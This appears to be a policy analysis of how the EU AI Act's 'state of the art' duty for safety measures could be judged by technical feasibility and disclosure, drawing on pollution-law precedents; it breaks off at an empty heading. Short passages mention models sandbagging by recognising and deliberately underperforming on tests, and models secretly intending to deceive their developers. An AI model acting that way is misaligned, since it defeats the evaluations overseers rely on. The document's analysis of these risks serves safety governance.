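# Availability as a test for state-of-the-art AI safety measures: technical feasibility and partial disclosure

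## The duty to meet the state of the art, and where availability comes in

Availability is one of three tests that researchers at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and The Future Society, a policy nonprofit, proposed in April 2026 for deciding which AI safety measures count as "state of the art" under European Union rules. A measure passes if AI companies can adopt it now and can learn enough about it to do so. Some such test is needed because the EU requires developers of the most advanced AI models to use state-of-the-art methods in several parts of their safety work, but neither the statute nor the code of practice that adds detail to it explains how a developer or the regulator should recognise one.

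### Who owes the duty

The statute is the AI Act, part of which covers general-purpose AI models. These models can do many kinds of task, and other firms build them into their own products. A company that develops such a model and places it on the EU market is a "provider", and every provider has documentation and copyright duties. Providers whose models carry "systemic risk" have stricter duties. The Act defines this as a risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (Help Net Security, 2026) lists the Commission's examples, which include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation.

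In practice, the first sign that a model belongs in this class is the amount of computation used to train it. Under Article 51, reproduced in *CHAPTER V* by the law firm Hannes Snellman, the Act presumes that a model has the relevant capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). The Commission can amend this threshold as technology changes. When the Code came out in 2025, *How to Comply with the AI Act*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), placed GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet above the threshold. Their makers have since surpassed all four models.

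Article 55(1), as reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 55*, requires these providers to evaluate their models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. Providers must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at Union level, meet cybersecurity requirements, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises general-purpose models. The phrase "state of the art" applies only to the evaluation duty, and the Act does not explain it.

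The legislators left it open to guard against obsolescence. A policy brief from the think tank interface describes the usual dilemma of regulating a fast-moving technology: very specific rules are obsolete before they apply, and vague ones leave companies unsure what compliance looks like. The task of reducing that uncertainty fell to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025. Only its Safety and Security chapter matters here, and "the Code" means that chapter from now on.

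Signing the Code is voluntary. The European Commission says on its page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that signatories can show compliance with the Act by adhering to the Code, with less paperwork and more legal certainty. The page lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, while xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. A provider that doesn't sign must still meet every obligation in Article 55 and prove compliance some other way.

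It is less clear how much protection signing the Code gives. The legal article *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes compliance with the Code as giving a "presumption of conformity" with the Act. But Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, state in its objectives that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The two statements may be compatible, since a regulator can rebut a presumption. Still, a signatory would be unwise to assume that signing settles whether its methods were good enough.

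That argument now has consequences because the duties have applied since 2 August 2025 and the AI Office gained the power to enforce them a year later. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) explains that the Office can demand documentation, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures under Articles 91 to 93. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) adds that the Commission can restrict a model's access to the market and fine its provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026, on the 24th according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and on the 29th according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Mätzler reports that providers of systemic-risk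 models received extra questions on Article 55. According to Mondaq, one set of requests covered safety, security, independent external evaluation and the monitoring of models already on the market.

### Best practice, state of the art and beyond

The Code's glossary in effect ranks safety measures at three levels. The lowest is "best practice", which Samwald and colleagues define as the processes and techniques that providers of systemic-risk models themselves accept as best for assessing and mitigating systemic risks at a given time. Next is "state of the art", defined as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". The highest level is "more innovative" measures, which go beyond the state of the art. These have no glossary entry of their own and are mentioned only in the definition of "appropriate", which covers measures at any of the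 three levels that are suitable and necessary for their purpose.

The two lower rungs are defined in quite different ways. Best practice depends on the opinion of a handful of companies, so in principle one could establish it by asking them. The state of the art is defined only by its position relative to best practice. The definition doesn't specify whose acceptance counts or how to tell the forefront from a promising idea.

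If providers already accept a measure as the best there is, it is fairly safe to infer that they can use it. That inference no longer holds when the law demands something beyond accepted practice. The forefront of research may well include techniques that nobody has run on a full-sized commercial model, or that work in one laboratory but are unknown in the others. A standard set above common practice therefore needs a separate test, such as availability, to exclude measures that providers cannot use, and the glossary contains no such test.

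Read literally, the definition also removes a measure from the state of the art as soon as providers generally accept it as the best, because it has then become best practice. If nothing better had appeared in the meantime, no measure would count as state of the art, and a duty to use "at least" the state of the art would be a duty to use something that does not exist. Presumably nobody intended this. Under one of its recitals, signatories are to interpret the Code in light of its purpose, which is probably enough to avoid this result, but the definition settles little on its own.

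### Where the Code demands it

The requirement to meet the state of the art appears throughout the Code's provisions on assessing risk. It also applies to the Framework, the document in which a provider sets out its general policy for managing systemic risk.

| Provision | What must be state-of-the-art |
|---|---|
| Measures 1.1 and 1.3 | The Framework, both when the provider creates it and after each update |
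| Measure 3.2 | Model evaluations: tests of what a model can do, what it tends to do and what effects it has |
| Measure 3.3 | Methods of risk modelling, which trace the pathways from a model to a harm |
| Measure 3.4 | Methods of estimating how probable and how severe the harm is |
| Appendix 2.2 | The light benchmarks a provider may use to show that a new model is no riskier than an earlier one |
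| Appendix 3.2 | Elicitation: the technical work of drawing out a model's full abilities during a test |
| Appendix 3.3 | Techniques for testing whether safety mitigations work |

A model can look harmless in a test because the testers gave it poor tools or too little computing time, or because it recognised the test and deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging. Appendix 3.2 requires elicitation techniques that minimise both risks. Testers must at least match the skill of the people who would misuse the model in the scenario under study.

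Under two further provisions, the standard can change over time, so a method that was adequate at a model's release may not remain so while the model is still on sale. Under Measure 7.6, a provider may have to update its Model Report, which accounts for one model's risks and safeguards, when, for example, the state of the art in evaluation methods materially improves. Measure 1.3 requires a provider to reassess its Framework at least every twelve months.

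The table does not include safety mitigations, the measures that reduce risk. Under Measure 5.1, these need only be "appropriate", which includes being sufficiently robust against people who try to defeat them. Best practice can qualify as appropriate under the glossary's definition. What counts as state of the art therefore affects first how a provider measures risk, and only then how it reduces that risk.

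However, the gap between the two is narrower than it looks. In recital (a), Samwald and colleagues have signatories recognise that appropriate measures will "often" require at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the systemic risk. Ruling out a risk conclusively is hard in a field where tests are uncertain. A state-of-the-art requirement can also apply indirectly. Suppose a provider blocks a model's answers about weapons with a standard filter that every competitor uses. If the provider's case for release depends on that filter, the provider must test it under attack, and Appendix 3.3 requires state-of-the-art techniques for doing so.

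### An older definition that points the other way

The Commission defines "state of the art" differently in its request for the European standards organisations to draft technical standards in support of EU policy on AI. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a catalogue of risks and safety measures for general-purpose AI, reproduces that definition. It describes the state of the art as a developed stage of technical capability at a given time, based on consolidated findings of science, technology and experience, and "accepted as good practice in technology". This does not necessarily include the latest research if it is still experimental or technologically immature.

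This definition puts the state of the art at roughly the level that the Code's glossary reserves for best practice. A method that is new, well supported by evidence and not yet in general use could therefore satisfy the Code but not the standardisation request. In AI, a risk is often known long before there is a mature way to manage it. The catalogue treats knowledge of the risks it documents as part of the state of the art, yet it labels some of its measures for managing them "experimental".

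One could also object that the request's definition is nearly circular, since the practice the law expects of a company is the practice already accepted as good. This does little harm in a mature industry, where acceptance rests on long experience and many independent engineers. Advanced AI has few providers and little settled experience. If acceptance among those providers decides what is good practice, the companies under the duty largely set its content, and a slow industry would face a low standard. The reference to consolidated findings of science offers some protection, but not much where few findings have consolidated.

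Medical device regulation shows the danger of relying too heavily on the phrase "state of the art". In *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) examined an early draft of the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, a separate category from general-purpose models. The draft required risks to be reduced "as far as possible", closely following the wording of the EU's rules on medical devices. The Commission had insisted that, for devices, this wording left no room for economic considerations, and the bodies that certify devices reported that they no longer knew where risk reduction could stop. Some consultants told their clients to keep their cost-benefit analysis in a separate document. Assessors now take state-of-the-art measures as evidence that a manufacturer has done all it could, so one indeterminate standard depends on another. Fraser and Bello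 y Villarino expected the same for high-risk AI. They argued that indeterminate duties tempt companies to fudge where they stop reducing risk, which seems to apply equally to Article 55.

### The memo's proposal

*Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (Eder, Oueslati et al., 2026) proposes a way to define "state of the art". The policy memo has seventeen authors, including Marta Ziosi, a former vice-chair of one of the working groups for the Code. According to a summary that The Future Society (2026) published under the same title, experts in AI and other high-risk fields discussed an early version at a workshop on 22 October 2025, and some of them became co-authors.

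Eder and colleagues' central claim is that the state of the art is a "process-driven concept" that emerges not only from provider practice but also from scientific discourse among scholars, civil society and independent experts. The argument starts from the glossary, where best practice rests on acceptance by providers. The Future Society reasons that if the state of the art is to go beyond best practice, the wider community of experts must validate it instead of the providers. Anyone, including a company, may advance the forefront if the evidence is sound. Peer review, independent reproduction of a result, or a structured survey of expert judgement would each be sufficient.

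The Code's wording does not force this conclusion. "The forefront" could also mean whatever the single most careful provider does, in which case a company's own practice would still set the standard. Two considerations favour the memo's reading. The glossary places research and governance beside technology, and much of both happens outside the companies. A provider also has an obvious interest in claiming to be ahead of its peers. Martino Lena similarly complains that, under current enforcement, the AI Office works with definitions that providers partly supply, and that providers decide for themselves matters such as when to stop testing, without having to disclose these as decisions.

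The memo proposes three tests, based on precedent from EU law, to make judgements about the state of the art comparable. Availability means that a measure must be technically feasible for providers to adopt. EU pollution law already uses the term "available" techniques. Proportionality means weighing a measure's effectiveness against its burden, with the precautionary principle justifying more demanding measures where risks are high or uncertain. Verifiability means that claims about a measure must be open to independent scrutiny, with documented methods and, for empirical tests, reproducible results.

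The tests belong to a process with three steps:

1. Monitoring, to find gaps in current risk management, for example after a new risk emerges.
2. Innovation and evidence sharing, in which any actor can develop a measure that fills a gap and submit it to the AI Office.
3. Assessment and communication. The AI Office decides whether the measure meets the criteria and announces the result, with help where necessary from the Scientific Panel, a body of independent experts that advises on enforcement of the Act.

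So under the memo, experts validate a measure, but the regulator makes the final decision on its status. This partly addresses the worry that experts on AI risk disagree and that no discourse among them would produce a list by a given date. The Future Society adds recommendations for implementing the process, including official guidance on how to assess effectiveness, secure channels for submitting evidence, and a register of current state-of-the-art measures.

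### Feasibility and disclosure

Availability has two requirements, feasibility and disclosure. A measure is feasible if a competent provider can build it and run it on a real model with existing knowledge and tools. The disclosure requirement is implied by an exception in the memo. The Future Society explains that availability "may not require full public disclosure". A provider may reveal only part of a method if sharing all of it would create a security problem or make the method less effective. This exception makes sense only if availability normally requires some disclosure. That requirement is reasonable because a company cannot adopt a technique it has no way of learning about.

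A safety measure can meet one of the two requirements without meeting the other. A research paper may describe in full a method for proving that a model will never behave in a certain way, though no one has managed it for a model of commercial size. Conversely, a provider may have a detection system in daily operation but keep its design entirely secret, so competitors cannot adopt it. The memo's test would exclude the unproven method as aspirational. Its treatment of the secret system depends on how much the provider reveals and whether the reason for withholding the rest is valid under the memo. The summary mentions security and effectiveness as reasons, but not commercial advantage.

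Availability is also distinct from proportionality and precaution. Expense is a matter for proportionality, so a very costly measure can still be available. Precaution may justify placing a heavier burden on a provider, but it can't make an unworkable technique work. If no feasible measure exists, the provider still may not carry on while systemic risk is unacceptable, because the Code separately bars it from doing so. Availability is harder to separate from verifiability. Outside experts cannot check details that a provider withholds under the disclosure exception, yet the memo calls for measures to be both partly secret, where necessary, and open to independent scrutiny.

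### Whether the AI Office has taken it up

By early December 2026, there was no public sign that the AI Office had adopted the memo's tests, or any other test for the state of the art. It has been clarifying other parts of the Code. In October the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report on how to interpret the provisions on responsibility within a company. Its earlier workshop report, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, covers who may evaluate a model from outside. The Signatory Taskforce, in which the AI Office and the signatories discuss how to apply the Code, has taken up risk forecasting and harmful manipulation, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*.

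The memo's third step would partly depend on the Scientific Panel, whose members the Commission appointed only in June 2026. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, they were still working out the scope of their first tasks on 23 November. Evaluations were on the agenda, so the panel may still take up the subject. Meanwhile, the duty applies. Under Measure 10.1 of the Code, a signatory that relies on a method as state of the art must keep a written justification for choosing it and give that justification to the AI Office on request.

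## What makes a measure technically feasible

Eder and colleagues contrast technically feasible measures with purely aspirational ones. People would need more detail to apply the test consistently. Environmental law is the obvious place to look, because regulators of factories and power stations have had to decide for decades whether a cleaner technique is usable or only theoretical.

### Available and emerging techniques in EU law

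The European Union's Industrial Emissions Directive (*Directive 2010/75/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2010) requires large industrial plants and livestock farms to operate under permits. Authorities base the permit conditions on "best available techniques", and the Directive defines each word. "Techniques" includes the design, operation and dismantling of a plant as well as its equipment. "Best" means most effective at protecting the environment as a whole. "Available" has the longest definition, in Article 3(10)(b), which legislators amended in 2024.

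The availability test first requires that someone has developed the technique "on a scale which allows implementation in the relevant industrial sector". Development only has to make implementation possible, so a technique can be available before any plant in the sector has installed it. A laboratory result is not enough, because scaling it up to the size of a plant may fail.

The technique must also be economically and technically viable, taking its costs and advantages into account. Technical viability presumably means that the technique works in the ordinary running of a plant, without its inventor's supervision. The Directive defines the emission levels associated with a technique as those that plants obtain under normal operating conditions, averaged over a stated period.

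The last condition is that the technique be "reasonably accessible to the operator", the company that runs the plant. The technique need not be in use in the EU or come from an EU manufacturer, but the operator must realistically be able to obtain it. Access is assessed for the individual company, unlike scale and viability, which mainly concern the industry. In AI, a single provider may keep a method secret, so other providers' access to it can depend more on disclosure than on engineering.

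Article 3(14) of the Directive defines an "emerging technique" as a novel one that, "if commercially developed", could protect people and the environment better than the best available techniques do, or equally well with greater savings. Such a technique does not yet count as available, even if it is better in principle than anything on the market. Many techniques at the forefront of AI research are presumably emerging in this sense. The reference documents that the Commission publishes for each industry describe emerging techniques alongside available ones, so companies can see what authorities may later expect.

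The European Union's Annex III lists twelve criteria for determining the best available techniques. One is whether comparable processes or methods "have been tried with success on an industrial scale". Because the processes need only be comparable, the trial may have taken place in a neighbouring industry. Other criteria include advances in scientific knowledge and the time a plant would need to introduce the technique. Authorities weigh the criteria together, so industrial success is strong evidence of availability but not a strict requirement. The nearest AI equivalent of industrial scale is a model of the size and kind that providers sell, either serving real users or undergoing a real evaluation before release.

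### The American top-down procedure

US law reaches a similar result through a procedure. A company that wants to build or substantially modify a major source of air pollution must use the "best available control technology". Permitting agencies, often those of the states, decide case by case what that is, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has long preferred that they use the "top-down" method in its 1990 workshop manual. The statute does not compel this method, but it has lasted. When EPA issued guidance on greenhouse gases in 2010, it kept the five steps it had recommended for twenty years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *EPA’s BACT Guidance for Greenhouse Gases from Stationary Sources*. The agency works through them as follows:

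1. List every available control option.
2. Strike out the options that are technically infeasible.
3. Rank the remaining options by how well they control the pollutant.
4. Beginning with the most effective, examine the side effects of each option, such as its cost, its energy use and any other environmental harm, and strike it out if these are unacceptable.
5. Select the most effective option that is left.

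The order prevents an applicant from starting with the cheapest device and arguing that it is good enough. It also separates feasibility from cost, because step 2 eliminates options only for engineering reasons.

In Step 2, as EPA (2010) describes it, a technology is feasible if someone has already demonstrated it on the type of source under review. Otherwise, it must be both available, meaning that a company can obtain it commercially, and applicable, meaning that the company could reasonably install and operate it at this particular source.

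Suppose that vendors sell a device for cleaning the exhaust of coal boilers, and an agency wonders whether a glassworks could use it. No glassworks has tried. The device is available, since anyone can order one, but it may not be applicable, because the furnace's exhaust may be too hot or may carry dust that clogs the device. An agency can confirm availability from a catalogue, but it needs someone who knows the furnace to judge applicability. Similarly, a safety technique that works on one company's AI model may not work on another's, and judging whether it would requires knowledge of the second model.

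The word "available" is broader at step 1 than at step 2. The federal guidelines for retrofitting older plants (reproduced in eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations) begin with the same two steps, and their step 1 covers any technology with practical potential for use on the unit. Agencies must consider technologies from similar industries, but they need not count one that nobody has yet used, or received a permit to use, at full scale, because EPA does not expect an owner to buy a device still unproven in practice.

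Two further rules in the retrofit guidelines carry over to AI. One is that the options include improvements to equipment already in place. In the guidelines' example, a power plant has a scrubber, a device that washes pollutants out of exhaust gas. It removes only 66% of the pollution, partly because 22% of the gas bypasses it. Redesigning the scrubber's internal parts would raise the figure to 78%, and also closing the bypass would raise it to 93%. An AI provider may have a filter that checks only part of its traffic. Extending the filter to the rest counts as a separate measure, and the provider can hardly call it infeasible when the filter already works on the part it covers.

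The review also does not require an owner to redesign the source. For example, the owner of a coal-fired generator need not consider building a gas turbine instead. This rule would excuse too much if it were applied to AI unchanged. Signatories of the Code recognise that they should manage risk along a model's entire lifecycle, including development before release. A technique that works only during training is applicable to the next model even if it is inapplicable to a finished one, so a finding on feasibility has to specify the stage of development it concerns.

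### How mature is mature enough

Both legal systems rely on judging how far a technique has come from idea to working equipment. Engineers rate this on a scale called technology readiness levels. NASA created the scale in 1974 to help it buy technologies at different stages of development for large space missions, according to KTN's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRL)*. The EU's Horizon 2020 research programme used a version with nine levels, which ETAG's *Technology Readiness Levels* (2020) reproduces. The right-hand column below is a rough translation for AI safety measures and has no official standing.

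| Level | Horizon 2020 definition, shortened | Possible AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | From basic principles to an experimental proof of concept | An idea, then a first result on a toy model |
| 4 | Validated in the laboratory | Works on a small research model |
| 5 | Validated in a relevant environment | Works on a large model with realistic inputs |
| 6 | Demonstrated in a relevant environment | A prototype works in a replica of a provider's service, with simulated users |
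| 7 | Prototype demonstrated in an operational environment | A prototype runs on some of a commercial model's real traffic, or in a real pre-release evaluation |
| 8 | System complete and qualified | The finished version passes its tests on that model |
| 9 | Proven in an operational environment | In routine use |

The step from level 6 to level 7 matters most for feasibility. *Annex 2—Technology Readiness Level (TRL) Scale*, from the Canadian government department ISED, accepts a simulated operational environment at level 6 but requires a prototype in a real one, such as an aircraft or a vehicle, at level 7, and calls this a major step up. The step may be even larger for AI safeguards, because simulated attacks include only what the testers thought of.

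Level 7 seems the right minimum for the Code. Level 9 would be too strict because it would admit a measure only after some provider had put it into routine use, and a standard meant to go beyond accepted practice should not have to wait for that. Level 6 would be too lenient because nobody has yet seen the measure work with real users or a real release schedule. The EU's phrase about a scale that "allows" implementation fits level 7 reasonably well, while the American retrofit guidelines emphasize full-scale operation, which suggests a somewhat higher level.

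Under this threshold, the providers subject to the duty could keep a technique out of the state of the art by all declining to try it. Only providers have commercial models and live traffic, so a university team may be able to bring a technique to level 6 but no further. If no provider tried it, the technique would remain "emerging" indefinitely. Researchers can partly solve this problem by working on large, openly released models. How much of the problem remains depends on who has to prove what, which is discussed below.

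Readiness levels are also limited because they describe a technique in isolation, so they cannot show whether it can be applied to a particular model. KTN considers them most useful in complex engineering projects that combine several half-developed technologies, such as those in aerospace and nuclear power. NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)* acknowledges that information systems need more precise categories than the basic definitions. The top level is especially hard to apply to AI. In the version used by ESA, the European Space Agency, a system reaches level 9 when successful missions have proven it in flight, and that record also counts as evidence for a second spacecraft of the same design. A new AI model differs from the previous one in ways its developer may not fully understand, so a safeguard may have to requalify for its level with each major release.

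### Cost, adoption and effectiveness

People often call a measure infeasible when they mean that it costs too much. EU pollution law encourages this by including economic viability in its definition of "available". The American procedure leaves cost until step 4, and the memo leaves it to proportionality, as do Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*. Several of them work at the AI Office, though they write in a personal capacity. They define burden as the effort of developing an evaluation and integrating it into a provider's existing infrastructure, the computing power and staff time needed to run it, and its intrusion into the provider's business. On that view, a provider that says its systems were not built for a certain test is usually making an argument about cost.

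If cost counts as part of availability, an expensive measure can be ruled out before anyone has compared its expense with the danger, as proportionality requires. Even if cost is left out of availability, a measure is infeasible when no amount of money would buy what it needs in time. For example, a check that required more computing chips than the world's factories could make in a year would be infeasible for everyone. The drawback of leaving cost out is that the harder decisions then depend on the proportionality test, which is unfinished. Mougan and colleagues report that regulators lack clear, scientifically grounded methods for deciding when an evaluation is proportionate.

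Adoption by competitors is good evidence that a measure is feasible, but it should not be the definition of feasibility. If one provider runs a measure on a commercial model, the measure can be run on at least that model. But a measure nobody uses may still be feasible, because companies may never have tried it or may have had no reason to. AQMD, an air-quality agency in California, treats adoption and feasibility separately. It can require a technology at a major plant either because someone has achieved it in practice or because it is technologically feasible and cost-effective. Other rules are based on adoption. According to eCFR, US standards for hazardous air pollutants require plants to match the best-controlled 12% of sources in their industry. Such a rule can make slower companies improve, but it gives the leading companies no better performer to match.

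Effectiveness is the hardest of the three to separate from feasibility, because an aspirational measure is one that nobody has shown to work, and that sounds like a judgment about effectiveness. The difference is that feasibility concerns whether a measure performs its function at all, while effectiveness concerns how much risk it removes. Pollution law appears to separate the two as well. Europe uses "best" for effectiveness and "available" for feasibility, and the United States assesses them in steps 3 and 2 respectively. To count as working, a filter meant to block certain requests must block some of them on a real model at a usable speed. Whether it blocks enough of them to be worth having is a question of proportionality, and Mougan and colleagues also place the requirement of a minimum level of effectiveness there.

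Their case study of three tests for whether a model can find and exploit software flaws illustrates the difference. HonestCyberEval gives the model the code segments that contain planted flaws, which makes the test cheap but makes the model's success only a weak sign of danger. BountyBench is closer to the conditions in which security experts work but takes more effort to set up. CyberGym covers more flaws and more kinds of flaws, and appears to cost the most. All three already run, so all are technically feasible, and the choice between them depends entirely on burden and on what each test can reveal.

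### Whose ability counts

A measure may be feasible for the best-equipped provider but not for the weakest. If a measure counted as feasible only when every provider could implement it, the least capable provider would set the limit for all, and a provider could lower its own obligations by not hiring safety engineers. If it counted as feasible whenever the leading provider could implement it, other providers might be required to adopt measures that depend on something only the leader has, such as a secret method or unique records.

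The industry is too small and changeable to base the standard on a typical provider, although that looks like a sensible compromise. In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting of the Code say they assumed that the rules for systemic risk would apply to only about five to fifteen providers. In a group that small, the best 12% is one company, or at most two, so the American formula would pick out the leader. An average would be unstable. The chairs and vice-chairs also warn that hundreds of models may pass the Act's computing threshold within a few years. If weaker companies joined the group, the typical provider would become less capable, and the standard would fall just as the number of risky models rose.

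A better reference point is a competent provider, one with the staff, tools and computing power that anyone building such a model should have. Negligence law similarly judges a surgeon by the skill surgeons should have, regardless of the surgeon's own ability. The Industrial Emissions Directive comes close to this standard by requiring that a technique be developed at the scale of a sector and be reasonably accessible to the operator. Under the competent-provider standard, a measure remains feasible for a provider that lacks a specialist, because it can hire one. The provider has a valid objection if it lacks something that no one will sell or teach it.

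Small companies do not need a weaker definition of feasibility, because the Code's recitals already allow small and medium-sized enterprises to comply in simplified ways, as far as proportionate. Mougan and colleagues likewise weigh a burden against the provider's size and capacity. They also consider how far the provider's constraints are self-inflicted, which is useful for judging feasibility too. For example, a company that releases its model for anyone to download cannot monitor what people do with it on their own computers. Monitoring is infeasible for that model because of how the company chose to release it, and the company could have considered this before the release.

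### Questions to ask of an AI measure

The following questions combine ideas from the two pollution regimes, the readiness scale and the memo. No law or guidance sets them out in this form. Their order matters because a "no" to either of the first two ends the inquiry.

1. Is the measure a defined technique with a function that someone can observe? A goal such as "a model that nobody can misuse" is not a technique.
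2. Has the technique performed that function on a real model under working conditions, at about readiness level 7? If not, it is emerging.
3. Could a competent provider obtain the knowledge, tools, staff and computing power to build it in the time allowed?
4. Could the provider install and run it on this particular model, at this stage of development and with this form of release?
5. If the answer to question 3 or 4 is no, is the obstacle technical? If it is expense, inconvenience or a commercial preference, the measure is feasible and the obstacle counts under proportionality.

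A fragment monitor is a hypothetical measure meant to catch people who obtain dangerous biological instructions by splitting them into harmless-looking questions over several weeks. It stores a short coded summary of each question about biology, and a second AI model regularly checks whether the summaries from one account add up to a dangerous project.

The monitor passes question 1, because testers can create accounts that ask for a dangerous procedure in pieces and count how many it flags. Suppose a university team has tried it on 5,000 simulated users. That is level 6, so the monitor is still an emerging technique. Provider A then runs it for six weeks on 5% of its real traffic, with 200 test accounts hidden among the customers, and it flags 130 of the test accounts. The monitor now passes question 2. Missing the other 70 is a serious weakness, but it affects how useful the monitor is,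 not whether it can run.

Provider A publishes the monitor's design, and its competitor, Provider B, could build a version in four months with engineers it already employs. If B's next yearly review of its Framework is eight months away, the monitor passes question 3. At question 4, B objects that it has promised its business customers to store nothing about their requests, and that running the monitor would cost an estimated €6 million a year. Neither obstacle is technical. B could renegotiate its contracts, and the AI Office would have to weigh that disruption and the €6 million against the risk. If data-protection law prohibited the storage, B could not lawfully use the monitor, but it should describe that obstacle as legal.

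Provider C has released its model for download and does not see the questions users ask it. The monitor therefore fails question 4 for that model, for a technical reason. C's next model is still in training, and the answer for it depends on how C decides to release it. The same measure can therefore be feasible for B, infeasible for C's current model and undecided for C's next one. A list of state-of-the-art measures would need to record these conditions beside each entry.

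### Who has to prove it

Under the American procedure, EPA's policy is that an applicant who wants an option removed from the step 1 list must show that it is infeasible. In the EU, the Commission organises an exchange of information among member states, industry, environmental groups and the European Chemicals Agency, and its conclusions on best available techniques become the reference for permits. An EU applicant has to outline the main alternatives it studied, but does not have to make the full case for which techniques are available. If no conclusions cover an activity, the permitting authority determines the best available techniques after consulting the operator.

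No official list of state-of-the-art AI safety measures exists, so AI is in much the same position as an activity that no conclusions cover. For now the Code relies on the providers' own records. On a narrow reading, Measure 10.1 requires a provider to justify only the method it chose. A provider could defend its chosen test well and never mention a better one it passed over. But the same measure also requires signatories to keep track of the "key decisions" in their risk assessment and mitigation, and a decision to reject a well-known technique as infeasible is surely one of them.

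A fair rule would split the burden of proof between those who propose a measure and the provider. Whoever claims that a measure belongs to the state of the art, whether a university, a competitor or the AI Office, should first show that it has worked on a real model. Otherwise, providers would have to refute every research paper that reports a promising idea. A provider that wants to leave the measure out should then have to explain why it cannot run it on its own model. Unlike most outsiders, the provider knows the model's design and can carry out a trial. It also has an interest in finding obstacles, so a bare assertion should carry little weight compared with a record of what its engineers tried and where the attempt failed.

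The same division helps with techniques stuck at level 6. If a technique has worked in a close replica and is held back only by lack of access to a commercial model, providers should have to either try it or give a technical reason for expecting it to fail. This goes further than the Code's text, which does not require providers to test other people's inventions, and some providers would no doubt resist it. A duty to justify choices does not reverse the burden of proof in the strict sense, because the Commission would presumably still have to establish a breach before fining a provider.

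The Code's recitals also recognise that a provider may "demonstrate equal or superior safety or security outcomes through alternative means" that are more efficient. A provider that relies on this must show that its alternative is at least as good as the standard measure, but need not prove that the standard measure is infeasible.

### Smokestacks and safeguards

All of this borrows from industries whose techniques are stable and easy to measure, and it may not transfer to AI. A scrubber that removed 93% of a pollutant last year will probably do so again this year, and an instrument in the chimney can confirm it. An AI safeguard's past results are a weaker guide because people who want to misuse the model constantly look for ways round it. Measurement is harder too. Mougan and colleagues point out that evaluation results are uncertain and vary with choices such as sampling, and that no single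 metric captures how informative an evaluation is. According to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* (2026), the International AI Safety Report found that technical safeguards are improving but still have significant limitations. Ten of the memo's seventeen authors also put their names to a research agenda by Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, so they hardly regard the field as settled.

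A filter's technical feasibility is much easier to establish than its effectiveness. It is hard to estimate how much danger a filter removes, and harder to compare it with a different kind of safeguard. But engineers can check in an afternoon whether the filter runs on a commercial model, how long it delays each answer and how many planted test requests it stops. These checks cover most of what feasibility requires.

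Pollution law is also less static than the objection implies. Annex III includes scientific advances among its criteria, and under the American retrofit guidelines, agencies should not treat technology decisions from the 1970s or early 1980s as the best control for existing plants. But the review process is too slow for AI. The EU aims to review each industry's reference document every eight years, and the exchange of information for a single document may take up to four years. An AI model may be obsolete before that exchange ends. A finding that an AI measure is feasible should therefore be dated, name the model on which the measure was demonstrated, and lapse unless renewed.

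The objection does succeed against one class of measures, those whose function nobody can yet observe. For example, a tool meant to detect whether a model secretly intends to deceive its developers may run smoothly on a commercial model and produce a score every time. But unless researchers have cases in which they know the model's real intentions, they cannot tell whether the score means anything. They can train a model to deceive and check that the tool catches it, but planted deception may differ from deception that arises on its own. Until researchers can show that results from the first carry over to the second, the tool has not passed question 2 and belongs with the emerging techniques.

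## Which AI safety measures are feasible now

Before the Code existed, expert opinion was the main evidence of which safety measures were feasible. In 2024 Risto Uuk, who later co-wrote the memo, and colleagues asked 76 experts whether each of 27 measures from the research literature would reduce systemic risk and whether it was technically feasible. The experts' fields included AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, weapons of mass destruction and discrimination. About 98% thought third-party audits before a model's release were feasible, and many of the other measures also won wide agreement.

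Such broad agreement is good evidence that there is no well-known obstacle, because at least one of the 76 specialists would probably have heard of it. It is weaker evidence that a provider could do the work. A survey has to name each measure in a few words, so experts could give the same answer about an "audit" even if some pictured a week of questioning the finished model and others pictured months inside the company with access to its training data. An expert on election interference may also know little about testing a large model. And when respondents rate most of the listed measures as feasible, the ratings don't show which are in daily use and which have been tried only once.

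Companies have since shown that the experts were right about audits, at least lighter ones. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card from a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, credits OpenAI with strong external testing. Appendix 3.5 of the Code now requires signatories to bring in independent evaluators for most new models. Signatories are exempt if they search early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and still find nobody qualified. A shortage of evaluators is therefore the most likely reason outside testing would be infeasible for a particular provider.

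### What company practice adds

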